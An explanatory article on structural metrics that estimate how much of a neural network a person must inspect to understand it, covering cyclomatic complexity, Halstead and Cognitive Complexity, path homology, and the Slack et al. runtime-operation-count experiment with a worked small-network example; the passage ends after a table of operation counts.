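# Structural metrics of how much a person must inspect to understand a neural network

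## What a structural metric of comprehension measures

A neural network computes its output through long chains of multiplication and addition, using numbers set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. A structural metric estimates how much of a network a person would have to read to understand it. Researchers have proposed several such metrics, all computed from the network's graph or from a run of the network, without collecting data from people. Some count arithmetic operations. Others count groups of nodes or paths between groups, or measure the size of a circuit, the subset of a network's parts to which researchers attribute one task. A few come from software engineering, where McCabe's cyclomatic complexity has counted independent paths through programs since 1976, and others only resemble software metrics. All of them are proxies for human comprehension, and only experiments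 with people can show whether a given proxy is good.

### A small network worked by hand

A network is easiest to picture as a graph, a set of nodes with edges running between them. The nodes stand in layers. The example here has 2 input nodes, two hidden layers of 3 nodes each ("hidden" means only that they lie between input and output) and 1 output node, or 2-3-3-1 for short. Every node has an edge to every node in the next layer, which makes 9 nodes and 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 edges. The numbers come from Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), who in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* printed the arithmetic as a worksheet for people to fill in. (Their text describes one hidden layer of 3 nodes, but the worksheet has two.)

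Each edge carries a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. A hidden node adds up the weighted values that reach it, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and applies a function called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. ReLU keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the node's activation, the value it takes on that particular input. For a node with two incoming edges:

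activation = max(0, weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + bias)

Node g in the first hidden layer has weights −0.21 and 0.05 and a bias of −0.58. For the inputs a = −85 and b = −17, the weighted inputs are −85 × −0.21 = 17.85 and −17 × 0.05 = −0.85, which sum to 17.00. Adding the bias gives 16.42, and ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive, so the activation of g is 16.42. The same steps give −112.91 for the neighbouring node h, which ReLU changes to 0. The whole calculation is shown below.

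| Node | Weighted sum | Bias | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | −2.42a + 0b | +0.84 | 206.54 | 206.54 |
| g | −0.21a + 0.05b | −0.58 | 16.42 | 16.42 |
| h | 1.32a + 0.06b | +0.31 | −112.91 | 0 |
| j | 0f + 0g + 0h | −0.83 | −0.83 | 0 |
| k | −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h | +4.09 | −221.19 | 0 |
| l | −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h | −0.73 | −85.06 | 0 |
| output | 0j + 2k + 0.57l | −4.78 | −4.78 | about 0.009 |

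The output node converts its total to a number between 0 and 1 using the formula 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) instead of ReLU. The network's answer is Yes if that number exceeds 0.5 and No otherwise. Here the answer is No.

### Full inspection without understanding

Twenty-five numbers, 18 weights and 7 biases, describe this network completely. Large networks are just as open to inspection. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that anyone can then read all its millions of weights and compute any activation. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

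Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is based on compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a comparably short account of how to value a position in Go, and a network that plays Go well has to hold the knowledge that such an account would leave out. They argued that the same is true of recognising everyday objects, because most of what a person knows about balloons or dogs doesn't follow from any general principle. They noted that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even the shrunken versions. They were writing in 2019 and left open the possibility that somebody might find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Their premise that understanding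 requires a compact description also rests mostly on the intuitions of people who build these systems, as they more or less admit.

Still, the small network supports them. If the printed weights are exact, node j receives only zeros and has a negative bias, so its activation is 0 on every input and a reader can cross it out along with its four edges. For whole-number inputs with b between −200 and 200, the rest of the network answers Yes when a is zero or more and No when a is negative. A negative a raises f, which enters k and l with negative weights and keeps both too low to overcome the output's bias of −4.78. When a is zero or more, k stays above 3.2, and twice that is more than enough to overcome the bias. Knowing this means understanding why the network answers as it does, but a reader could check all 25 numbers without noticing it. A count of nodes and edges would also be the same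 for a 2-3-3-1 network that had no such short rule.

### Simulating, predicting a change, grasping the whole

People who say they want to understand a model may want different things. One is to run it by hand on a given input and get the right output, which is the task on the worksheet. Another is to say what happens when the input changes a little. Slack and colleagues call this "what if" local explainability, and their follow-up question is what the answer becomes when a drops from −85 to −89. Lowering a raises f and g, which both push k and l further below zero, so the answer is still No and a second worksheet isn't needed. The last and most demanding is to grasp the whole mechanism for every input, and the rule about the sign of a comes very close to providing that.

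The two local aims have practical uses. Slack and colleagues imagine a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learning model. The lawyer may want to check that the score follows from the client's data, and to argue about how much it would change if some detail were different. Neither task requires a theory of the whole model, but an investigator looking for bias across thousands of cases needs something closer to such a theory. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) makes a similar distinction between local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for one decision, and global interpretability, which concerns the patterns present in general.

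The first aim is called simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described it as the ability to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. So no family of models is inherently interpretable. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) or a linear model with thousands of terms.

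Lipton also noticed that simulatability could depend on either the size of the whole model or the work that a single prediction takes. These differ greatly for trees. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but a single prediction uses only ten of them. In a fully connected network, every input passes through every edge, so the two quantities look alike. ReLU makes them differ somewhat. On the input above, h, j, k and l all have activation 0, so the six edges that leave them contribute nothing to the answer. The definition of a metric must specify whether a reader should count those edges.

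Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, placed simulatability beside two other properties that make a model easier to understand:

- Sparsity means that few of the parameters differ from zero. In the example network 13 of the 18 weights do.
- Modularity means that a person can interpret some meaningful portion of the model on its own.
- Simulatability, in their version, means that the intended audience can simulate and reason about the entire decision-making process, for any input.

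Their example of modularity is a model of pneumonia deaths, fitted to 14,199 patients, that adds up separate curves for separate variables and pairs of variables. Researchers found, by inspecting the parts rather than simulating the full model, that it associated asthma with a lower risk of dying. This pattern was in the hospital data because patients with asthma had received aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have given those patients low priority. Their example of simulatability is a list of seven if-then statements that predicts strokes, which a doctor can run mentally. The three properties are not independent. Upadhya and Cohen (2024), who adopted all three as design requirements for *NeurCAM*, a model that sorts data into groups, observed that a person can often recreate a model's predictions only if the model is already sparse and modular.

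Murdoch and colleagues require more for simulatability than Slack and colleagues do. In the narrow sense, simulating a network means working out its output for a given input by following its steps. A participant who completes the worksheet correctly has done this but may have no idea what the network does. From here on, "simulatability" has the narrow sense, which is the one that experimenters can score, but they have not agreed on how to score it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas an earlier study used the distance between a person's estimate and the true output.

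### Proxies and the three levels of evaluation

Researchers use proxies because asking people is slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of interpretability into three levels by how much of the real situation they keep. Application-grounded evaluation keeps all of it. For example, doctors use the explanation while making diagnoses, and the experimenter checks whether they make fewer errors. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how to change the input to get a different output. For the example network, that change would be to raise a to zero. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights, and shows that one model scores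 better on it than another.

Most structural metrics of neural networks sit at this last level. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once somebody had already validated the class of models or the property with human subjects. They also accepted it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A count of edges is a reasonable proxy for comprehension if earlier experiments have shown that people do worse as the number of edges grows, but without those experiments that relationship is only a hypothesis.

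Another difficulty is that a metric may count unlike units as equal. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, a term they connect with the way people group items in memory, and they ask whether different kinds of chunks are comparable. A prototype, meaning a whole example that stands for a category, can hold far more information than a single input variable, so it may not be as easy to handle. The same doubt applies to nodes. In the example network, k combines three earlier activations and j is always zero, but a node count counts each of them as one.

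Few papers report the kind of validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make models understandable. Only 253 used terms that suggested a test with people, and 128, or 0.7%, had run one. The search covered titles and abstracts, so it will have missed human studies that the abstract didn't mention, and it excluded workshop papers. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if it had missed nine out of ten human studies, the true figure would be only 7%.

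People's ratings of an explanation are also an unreliable measure of how much it helps them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods by how well they helped users predict a model's behaviour. Two of the five produced clear improvements, each in only some of the tests, and users' ratings of explanation quality did not predict which explanations worked. A metric that agrees with people's impressions of simplicity may therefore fail to track what they can do, such as predict the model's behaviour.

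Counts are still used as stand-ins for mental effort. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets, measuring interpretability by the number of non-zero coefficients in linear models and the total number of nodes in trees. It described these counts as "bounds on the cognitive effort" of understanding a model, and used them because people's judgements are subjective and hard to standardise across so many models. The paper compared only models of the same family, since a coefficient and a tree node have no common scale. Among trees, it called the smaller ones more easily interpretable because they were smaller. That is plausible for two trees of the same kind, but showing that a node count bounds effort would require measuring how much effort a node takes to understand.

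*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) names its units after the reader's work. "Model inspection units" are the conditions that a reviewer must read to audit a complete model, and "instance inspection units" are the conditions consulted for an average prediction. These units turn Lipton's distinction between total size and work per prediction into something a computer can count. Krishnamoorthy's own method needs between 9 and 87 times fewer model inspection units than XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. Like Billa and colleagues, Krishnamoorthy works with tables of data and not with deep networks. A reviewer can at least read a tree condition such as "age over 60", whereas a single node in a deep network may have no plain-language meaning. Fewer units mean less to read, but a familiar condition counts the same as an obscure one, and only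 a test with reviewers could show how much time the reduction saves or how many mistakes it prevents.

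## Cyclomatic complexity applied to a network graph

Krishnamoorthy's inspection units count the conditions in a model. Software engineers have counted the conditions in programs for half a century, and some have tested their counts on readers. The best-known count comes from McCabe's *A Complexity Measure* (1976). McCabe wanted a rule for splitting large programs into testable, maintainable modules. The usual rule limited a module's length (to 50 lines at IBM, for example). He objected that 50 lines can contain 25 consecutive if-statements, which allow about 33.5 million routes through the program.

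### McCabe's count on a short program

McCabe's measure, cyclomatic complexity, works on a program's control-flow graph. Each node is a block of statements that run one after another, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. With E edges and N nodes, the formula is

V = E − N + 2P

where P is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single routine. This program adds up the positive numbers in a list:

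```
1  total = 0
2  for each x in list:
3      if x > 0:
4          total = total + x
5  print total
```

If each line is a node, control can pass from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or 5, from 3 to 4 or back to 2, and from 4 back to 2. That makes six edges and five nodes, so V = 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

The 3 is the number of linearly independent paths. An empty list takes the path 1-2-5, a list with one negative number takes 1-2-3-2-5, and a list with one positive number takes 1-2-3-4-2-5. Adding and subtracting copies of these three gives every other route. For example, a list of two positive numbers uses each edge as many times as two copies of the longest path minus one copy of the shortest. McCabe did not count all the routes because a loop can make their number infinite, though a later metric, NPATH, does count whole routes.

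A quicker way to get V is to count the decisions and add one. The program has a loop test and an if-test, so V is 3 again, and the 25 if-statements in a row give 26. Two conditions joined by "and" count as two decisions. Statements that don't branch add nothing, so a thousand lines of plain arithmetic have V = 1, which is a problem when applying the metric to neural networks.

McCabe advised programmers to keep V at or below 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". His evidence was informal. Members of one project gave him 24 Fortran subroutines that had caused them trouble, and he found that V was as high as 64. Their ranking of the subroutines by reliability agreed closely with his ranking by V. This agreement is encouraging for V as a measure of testing difficulty, but it doesn't show how hard the code was to read.

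V also doesn't measure how tangled the branches are, so McCabe proposed a companion measure, essential complexity. It is calculated by replacing every part of the graph that has a single entry and a single exit with one node, then computing V on what remains. In the program above, the if-test and its addition become one node, then the whole loop does, which leaves a straight line with V = 1. *On modularity in reactive control architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2022) explains that the programs with an essential complexity of 1 are exactly the structured ones, built from sequences, choices and loops. If line 4 could also jump to line 5, say when the total passed 100, the loop would have two exits and the program's essential complexity would be greater than 1.

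Shrinking matters for comprehension because a reader can work through a self-contained part once and treat it as a single step afterward. Biggar and colleagues proved that replacing a self-contained module in a robot controller affects the rest of the controller no more widely than replacing a single action, so engineers can verify the change locally. Their proof is about formal verification and doesn't establish whether human readers get the same benefit.

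### What Halstead and SonarSource changed

Halstead's 1977 measures count operators and operands instead of branches. Operators are symbols such as "=" and "+", and operands are the variables and constants they act on. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) gives the formulas.

- Volume = (all operators + all operands) × log₂(distinct operators + distinct operands)
- Difficulty = distinct operators × all operands / (2 × distinct operands)
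- Effort = difficulty × volume

Line 4 of the program has two operators, each used once, and two distinct operands, one of them used twice. Its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10, its difficulty is 2 × 3 / (2 × 2) = 1.5 and its effort is 15, but it adds nothing to the cyclomatic complexity V.

SonarSource, a company that makes tools for checking code, introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) summarises its three rules. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing to the score. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop or a condition, adds 1. A break inside another adds 1 more for each level of nesting. So the loop on line 2 adds 1, the if-test inside it adds 2, and the program scores 3. If the test came after the loop,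 the score would be 2, whereas V would be 3 either way. A switch statement, which chooses among a list of cases, adds only 1 however long the list is. McCabe's V grows with each case, although he exempted long lists of cases from his limit of 10.

In its own evaluation, SonarSource checked whether developers in 22 open-source projects fixed the code that the metric had flagged, and reported a 77% acceptance rate. Muñoz Barón and colleagues did not regard this as validation, since nobody had checked whether the flagged code was harder to understand.

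### How well the scores predict comprehension

To check, they narrowed 7,068 search results to ten usable data sets from experiments in which people read code. The sets contain about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets by students and professional programmers. For each snippet, they averaged the participants' results, then computed the correlation between these averages and Cognitive Complexity. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

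| What the experimenters measured | Studies | Snippets | Expected sign | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | + | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | − | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | − | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | + | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain deactivation | 1 | 12 | − | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 (three brain areas) |

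The result for time is the best evidence here that a score computed from code alone can track reading effort. The result for correct answers is much weaker, and in some experiments it had the wrong sign. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people slow down on harder code and so still get the answer right. That would fit the figures, but it would mean the metric predicts how long a reader takes and is a poor indicator of whether the reader understands. Most of the snippets were also simple, with a median Cognitive Complexity of 4 or less in nine of the ten data sets.

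Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 professional developers read 50 Java snippets, then compared the results with 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the developers' experience, including cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. Only one metric had even a weak correlation with the time developers took, at 0.11, and the strongest correlation with their ratings was −0.13. A larger sample gave similar results. Combining metrics helped somewhat, and Trockman and colleagues found a small but statistically significant relationship when they reanalysed the data. They thought a useful metric was possible but would need more data.

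A study by Kasto and colleagues of students' answers in the final exam of a first Java course is directly relevant to the difference between simulating a model and understanding it. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated significantly with performance on tracing questions, in which students worked out a program's output by hand. Neither correlated significantly with performance on questions that asked students to explain in plain English what the code did. The programs were only one or two methods long, so the finding may not extend to larger ones. Still, it is what we would expect if counting branches measures the work of following steps and has little to do with understanding their purpose.

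Brain-imaging studies have not supported cyclomatic complexity either. In an early experiment by Peitek and colleagues, 16 students worked out the output of 12 Java snippets inside an fMRI scanner, which records changes in brain activity. Higher Halstead scores were associated with signs of greater concentration, as were higher scores on DepDegree, which counts links between the places where a program sets a variable and the places where it uses it. Lines of code had the weakest relationship with concentration, but higher cyclomatic complexity was associated with lower concentration. Twelve snippets are too few for firm conclusions, as the experimenters warned. *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, a 2021 fMRI study by Peitek, Apel and colleagues, started from the objection that metrics rely on simple properties of code and rarely consider human cognition. Its data supported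 earlier warnings about the metrics' validity.

*From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2023) states in its subtitle that understanding code depends on the brain as well as on the code. But V is the same for a first-year student and for the person who wrote the program. Refining the formula cannot remove that limit, because it takes no information about the reader as input.

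Mens cites early work showing that Halstead's measures and cyclomatic complexity correlate strongly with each other and with lines of code. Adding statements that don't branch leaves V unchanged, but longer programs tend to have more branches. If readers take longer over code with a high V, it may be because there is more of it to read. Gill and Kemerer proposed dividing V by the number of lines for this reason. The correlations in the table above are not adjusted for length.

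The most recent test used language models instead of human readers. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, asked two code models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama-7b, to predict the output of 300 Python functions without showing any reasoning. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy fell from 94% on the simplest functions to 53% on the most complex, and CodeLlama's fell from 87% to 47%. Cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth, a count of decision points and Halstead volume all correlated with correct answers at between −0.33 and −0.43, and none was clearly better than the rest. The models also answered questions about the meaning of 60 of the functions, such as what a function was for. Accuracy on these questions fell less, by 25 and 30 percentage points, broadly in line with what Kasto and colleagues found for students. But all 72 functions in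 the most complex group came from two collections of harder problems, so something other than branching may have made them hard, and a language model's errors are weak evidence about a person's.

### One network, three scores

The 2-3-3-1 network of the previous section has 18 edges and 9 nodes. McCabe's graphs must have a single entry, so we add one node with an edge to each of the two inputs. The graph then has E = 20 and N = 10, so V = 20 − 10 + 2 = 12.

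The same network can also be written as a program, with an if-statement at each of the six hidden nodes that replaces a negative total with zero. These six decisions give V = 7. (Testing whether the output exceeds 0.5 would add one more decision.) Programmers more often write networks as matrix multiplications and apply ReLU by calling a library's maximum function. That version contains no if-statements, so its V is 1. All three versions compute the same output for every input.

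| Version of the network | Cyclomatic complexity | Essential complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network graph with an entry node | 12 | 12 | not defined |
| Code with six if-statements | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Branch-free matrix code | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores differ because an edge means something different in each graph. In a control-flow graph, the edges leaving a node are alternatives, and the program takes one at a time. In a network graph, every edge carries a number on every input. The formula still returns 12, but that 12 does not count alternative routes through the network.

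The 7 does come from real alternatives, since each ReLU either passes its total on or blocks it. Six ReLUs allow up to 64 patterns of passing and blocking, or 32 here, because node j always blocks. The matrix code still contains these alternatives, inside the maximum function. Counting that function as a separate routine with one decision would set P to 2 and add its score of 2 to the main routine's 1, for a total of 3. Writing the hidden layers as three nested loops, over layers, nodes and incoming edges, with a single ReLU test inside, would give 5 for hidden layers of any size. The code's score therefore depends at least as much on the programmer's style as on the network.

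Scoring the graph avoids this problem, but in a wide network V is almost the same as the number of weights. For any fully connected network with one output and an added entry node, V equals the number of weights, minus the number of hidden and output nodes, plus one. Here that is 18 − 7 + 1 = 12. In a wide network the weights far outnumber the nodes, so subtracting the nodes barely changes the total. This overlap with size is even closer than the one between a program's cyclomatic complexity and its lines of code, and a reader who knows the network's size learns almost nothing more from V.

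Essential complexity doesn't help, because the score stays at 12. Each node after the inputs receives an edge from every node in the previous layer, so no group of nodes smaller than the whole graph has a single entry and a single exit, and nothing can be collapsed. By McCabe's standard the graph is completely unstructured, while the six if-statements form a fully structured program because each one is self-contained and can be collapsed.

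None of these scores depends on the values of the weights either. Node j outputs zero on every input, so deleting it and its four edges changes no answer, but it lowers the graph's V from 12 to 9. The short rule from the previous section, that the network answers Yes when a is zero or more, needs one decision and has V = 2, but the graph would score 12 even if its weights allowed no such rule.

Counts of incoming and outgoing links have the same weakness. Henry and Kafura's measure, as Mens describes it, multiplies a module's incoming links (fan-in) by its outgoing links (fan-out) and squares the result. Nodes j and k both have three incoming edges and one outgoing edge, so both score (3 × 1)² = 9, although j does nothing and k almost entirely determines the answer. In software, Kitchenham found that lines of code and the number of branches were better than this measure at identifying modules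 that were prone to change or faults, or that developers thought complex.

DepDegree would make more sense than V as a software metric for a network graph, because its edges, like the network's, represent values passing from one place to another. With each node written as one statement, the example network has a DepDegree of 18, which is just its number of weights.

### Path homology

Huntsman (2020), in *Path homology as a stronger analogue of cyclomatic complexity*, tried to improve on McCabe's count by using the direction of the edges. A connected graph has E − N + 1 independent loops if we ignore direction. (McCabe's V is one higher because he adds an imaginary edge from the exit back to the entry.) Path homology, a method from topology (the mathematical study of shapes), distinguishes loops that are real holes from loops that are filled in. It also detects holes in higher dimensions,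 such as the hollow inside a sphere.

The example network shows how a loop gets filled. Input a reaches node k through f and also through g, and the four edges involved form a loop that V counts. Path homology computes the boundary of the path a-f-k by deleting each node in turn, with alternating signs:

boundary of a-f-k = (f-k) − (a-k) + (a-f)

The network has no edge from a to k, so this boundary is not allowed by itself. The boundary of a-g-k contains the same missing edge, so subtracting one boundary from the other cancels that edge and leaves only the four edges of the loop. The loop is therefore itself a boundary, which means it is filled and does not count as a hole. The same procedure works in every dimension. It finds the combinations of paths whose boundary is zero, discards those that are themselves boundaries, and counts the independent ones that remain. This count is the Betti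 number for that dimension.

Huntsman generated 20,000 random program outlines from if-statements and loops. In every outline, the number of one-dimensional holes equalled both E − N + 1 and the number of decisions, and there were no two-dimensional holes. The new measure therefore matched the old one on this structured code, although he had no proof that it always would. He then generated another 20,000 outlines from random jumps, and 55 of these had two-dimensional holes. The measures often disagreed on compiled versions of grep, a text-search program. In the most extreme case, a graph with 93 loops had only 6 one-dimensional holes. Huntsman argued that the edges around those 6 holes mark the most relevant structure in the graph. He based this on looking at the drawing, and did not test whether the smaller number predicts how long the code takes to read.

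A year earlier, *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks* (Chowdhury, Gebhart and colleagues, 2019) had applied the method to neural networks. It proved that a fully connected network with L layers, counting the input and output layers, has holes only in dimension L − 1. The number of holes is the product of the layer widths after subtracting 1 from each. For the 2-3-3-1 network that gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 0 = 0. The single output node produces the zero, so every fully connected network with one output scores 0, whether it has 18 weights or a billion. With a second output node, the example would score 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The count correctly describes the graph's topology, but it would be a very poor estimate of how much a person must inspect.

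Chowdhury and colleagues also studied a related method, directed flag complex homology, and proved that on these networks it counts loops, ignoring edge direction. For the example, the count is 18 − 9 + 1 = 10. In effect, they applied McCabe's formula, up to a constant, to neural networks, but they used it to describe architectures and did not claim that it measured comprehension.

Their one experiment with trained networks does use the weights. They trained a network with layers of 4, 10 and 3 nodes on the iris data set, a collection of flower measurements, from ten random starting points. The full graph has 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 two-dimensional holes, and its number of undirected loops happens to be 54 too. They then removed edges, weakest weights first, and recomputed the Betti numbers as they went. The number of two-dimensional holes fell gradually, and one-dimensional holes appeared for a while.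 They suggested that such patterns could help to locate parts of a network with specialised functions. If so, path homology would be more useful for showing a reader where to look than for estimating how much there is to read.

### The height of a decision tree

In *Which neural network makes more explainable decisions?*, software engineering researchers Zhang, Sun and Wang (2022) looked at a network's decisions rather than its wiring, and proposed two measurements of how often and how easily someone could explain them. According to SMU, the Singapore university where Sun is a professor, the approach breaks a network's choices down into a decision tree and measures the tree's height, which is the number of yes-or-no questions on the longest route to a decision. This is closer to nesting depth than to McCabe's V, which would count every question in the tree and add one. A full tree ten questions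 deep has a height of 10 and a V of 1,024.

For the 2-3-3-1 network, the tree has a height of 1 over the range where the rule about the sign of a holds. Deleting the dead node j would not change this height, but using different weights could. In this respect, tree height is a better guide to the network's behaviour than any count made on its graph, though it describes the network only to the extent that the tree's outputs match the network's.

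Zhang and colleagues found that existing networks often scored poorly. Robust training, which is meant to make a network resist small deliberate changes to its inputs, did not necessarily improve the scores, but retraining a network on samples that their algorithms generated did. This improvement isn't surprising, because the training samples came from the same measure. Showing that the retrained networks were easier for people to understand would require an experiment with readers.

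## Runtime operation counts tested on 1,000 people

The small network used so far comes from a worksheet that Slack and colleagues wrote for an experiment with readers. They wanted a number that a computer could calculate for any model and that would predict how well people could work with the model by hand. They mention McCabe's cyclomatic complexity as an existing measure of how understandable a whole program is. Their own candidate, the runtime operation count, is the number of operations a model executes on a single input. A person who simulates the model has to do roughly the same work, in their head or on a calculator, so more operations should mean more time and more mistakes.

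### From bytecode to a count

The models came from scikit-learn, a Python library that runs much of its arithmetic in faster compiled code. To see every operation, Slack and colleagues rewrote the prediction step in plain Python. Python translates a program into bytecode, a list of small instructions, before running it. Python's tracing tool normally reports one source line at a time, and a line can contain several operations, so they edited the compiled files to give each bytecode instruction its own line number. Their tracer then stopped at every instruction and counted arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) operations separately. Fetching a value from memory counted as arithmetic.

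Their example is a decision tree with two inputs. For a = −80 and b = 200, the tree gives its answer at depth 5, after 6 arithmetic and 11 Boolean operations, 17 in all. For a = −64 and b = 115, it gives its answer at depth 10, after 11 arithmetic and 21 Boolean operations, 32 in all. Each question costs three operations: one to fetch a value, one to test whether this node is an endpoint, and one to choose a branch. Both totals fit a simple formula:

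operations = 3 × depth + 2

The extra 2 operations are presumably the fetch and the endpoint test at the answer. A full tree ten questions deep has a cyclomatic complexity of 1,024, but a run through it takes at most 32 operations. The runtime count therefore measures the work per prediction, the second of Lipton's two quantities.

Only a computer needs some of these operations. A person reading a flow chart doesn't have to test whether a box is an endpoint, because they can see that no arrows leave it. Counting these operations hardly matters when comparing two trees, since the formula ranks trees by depth anyway. It matters more when comparing a tree with a network. Checking whether −80 is below some threshold and multiplying −85 by −2.42 each count as one operation, though the multiplication takes most people far longer.

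### How the experiment worked

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and paid them $3.50 each. Prolific put the average pay at $6.37 an hour, which implies that people spent about 33 minutes on the survey. Everyone had at least a high-school education. Each person worked with three models in random order: a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression. (A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. It is in effect the output node of the example network without any hidden layers.)

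Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they filled in blanks that led them through each multiplication and addition. The network had the same kind of blanks for every node, with one page per layer. After answering Yes or No, participants saw the same model with one input slightly changed and had to give the new answer. Their earlier calculations stayed on the screen, but they had no new blanks to fill in.

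The data were artificial, with two, three or five inputs named only by letters, so participants could not draw on knowledge of the subject. Every model was at least 99% accurate on its data. Slack and colleagues chose eight pairs of original and changed inputs for each model. Half of the correct answers were Yes, and the answer changed within half of the pairs, so someone who guessed, or who always repeated their first answer within each pair, would be right about half the time.

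Slack and colleagues registered two hypotheses in advance: as the operation count rose, people who answered correctly would take longer, and accuracy would fall. The analysis covers the 930 participants who said they had answered to the best of their ability and who solved a simple addition problem. In a first full run, some participants saw their own earlier work displayed incorrectly, so the researchers repeated the whole study. In the repeat, the survey ended early for two of the eight input pairs on one tree, so those pairs are missing from the results.

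The later workshop version by Slack and colleagues still describes the network as having one hidden layer, but the worksheet has two. With two inputs, one hidden layer would require 9 multiplications, while two hidden layers require 18. People filled in the worksheet, so 18 is the better guide to their effort.

### What people got right

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Expected from guessing |
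|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) | 465 (50%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) | 465 (50%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) | about 233 (25%) |

Trees did best on every task, by margins very unlikely to be due to chance. Logistic regression beat the network on the changed input and on both inputs together, but not clearly on the original input. Slack and colleagues suggest that the difference on the original input was unclear because the two models' worksheets looked so similar.

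They concluded that people could simulate all three models because scores on the original input were reliably better than guessing, which is a low bar. Suppose everyone either worked out the answer or tossed a coin. The network's score of 60% would then mean that about one person in five worked it out, since two of the other four would be right by luck. By the same calculation, roughly 27% would have worked out the answer for logistic regression and 54% for trees. Real participants don't divide so neatly, because a small arithmetic slip often leaves the answer on the right side of 0.5, but most of them probably did not complete the network's calculation without error, even with a blank to fill in for every step.

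In the test that Slack and colleagues used, the network's 499 on the changed input is not distinguishable from guessing. They multiplied each p-value by 28, the number of statistical comparisons they considered, so that a few lucky results wouldn't pass for findings. The p-value for the 499 is 0.78 with this correction and about 0.03 without it, so there may be a small real effect. Even then, a score of 54% would be of little use to anyone relying on the answer.

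People who followed a model's steps correctly were also more likely to predict a change correctly. For the network, 337 of the 556 people who got the original answer right (61%) also got the changed one right, compared with 162 of the 374 who got the original wrong (43%). For trees, the shares were 83% and 59%. The people who got both answers right may simply have been more careful or better at arithmetic.

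### Whether the count predicted difficulty

Participants took longer on models with more operations, whether time was measured on the original input, the changed input or the two combined. The rise on the original input was almost inevitable, because the worksheets guided people through the calculation one operation at a time, so a model with more operations had more blanks to fill in. The rise on the changed input is more informative, because participants weren't guided through the steps again. It was clearest for trees, where a person could answer by following the flow chart from the top a second time.

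For trees, accuracy fell on all three measures as the operation count rose. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for logistic regression or networks, so these plots don't fully support their abstract's unqualified claim that accuracy decreases as operations increase.

One reason is that the counts for those two model types hardly varied. A tree's count depends on which path the input takes, so the trees supplied many different values. A logistic regression or a network of fixed size performs the same operations on every input, and with four data sets each type had at most four counts. The ranges for the two types didn't overlap either. Counting only the multiplications and additions on the worksheets, and assuming two hidden layers throughout, gives these totals:

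| Inputs | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 |
| 5 | 10 | 54 |

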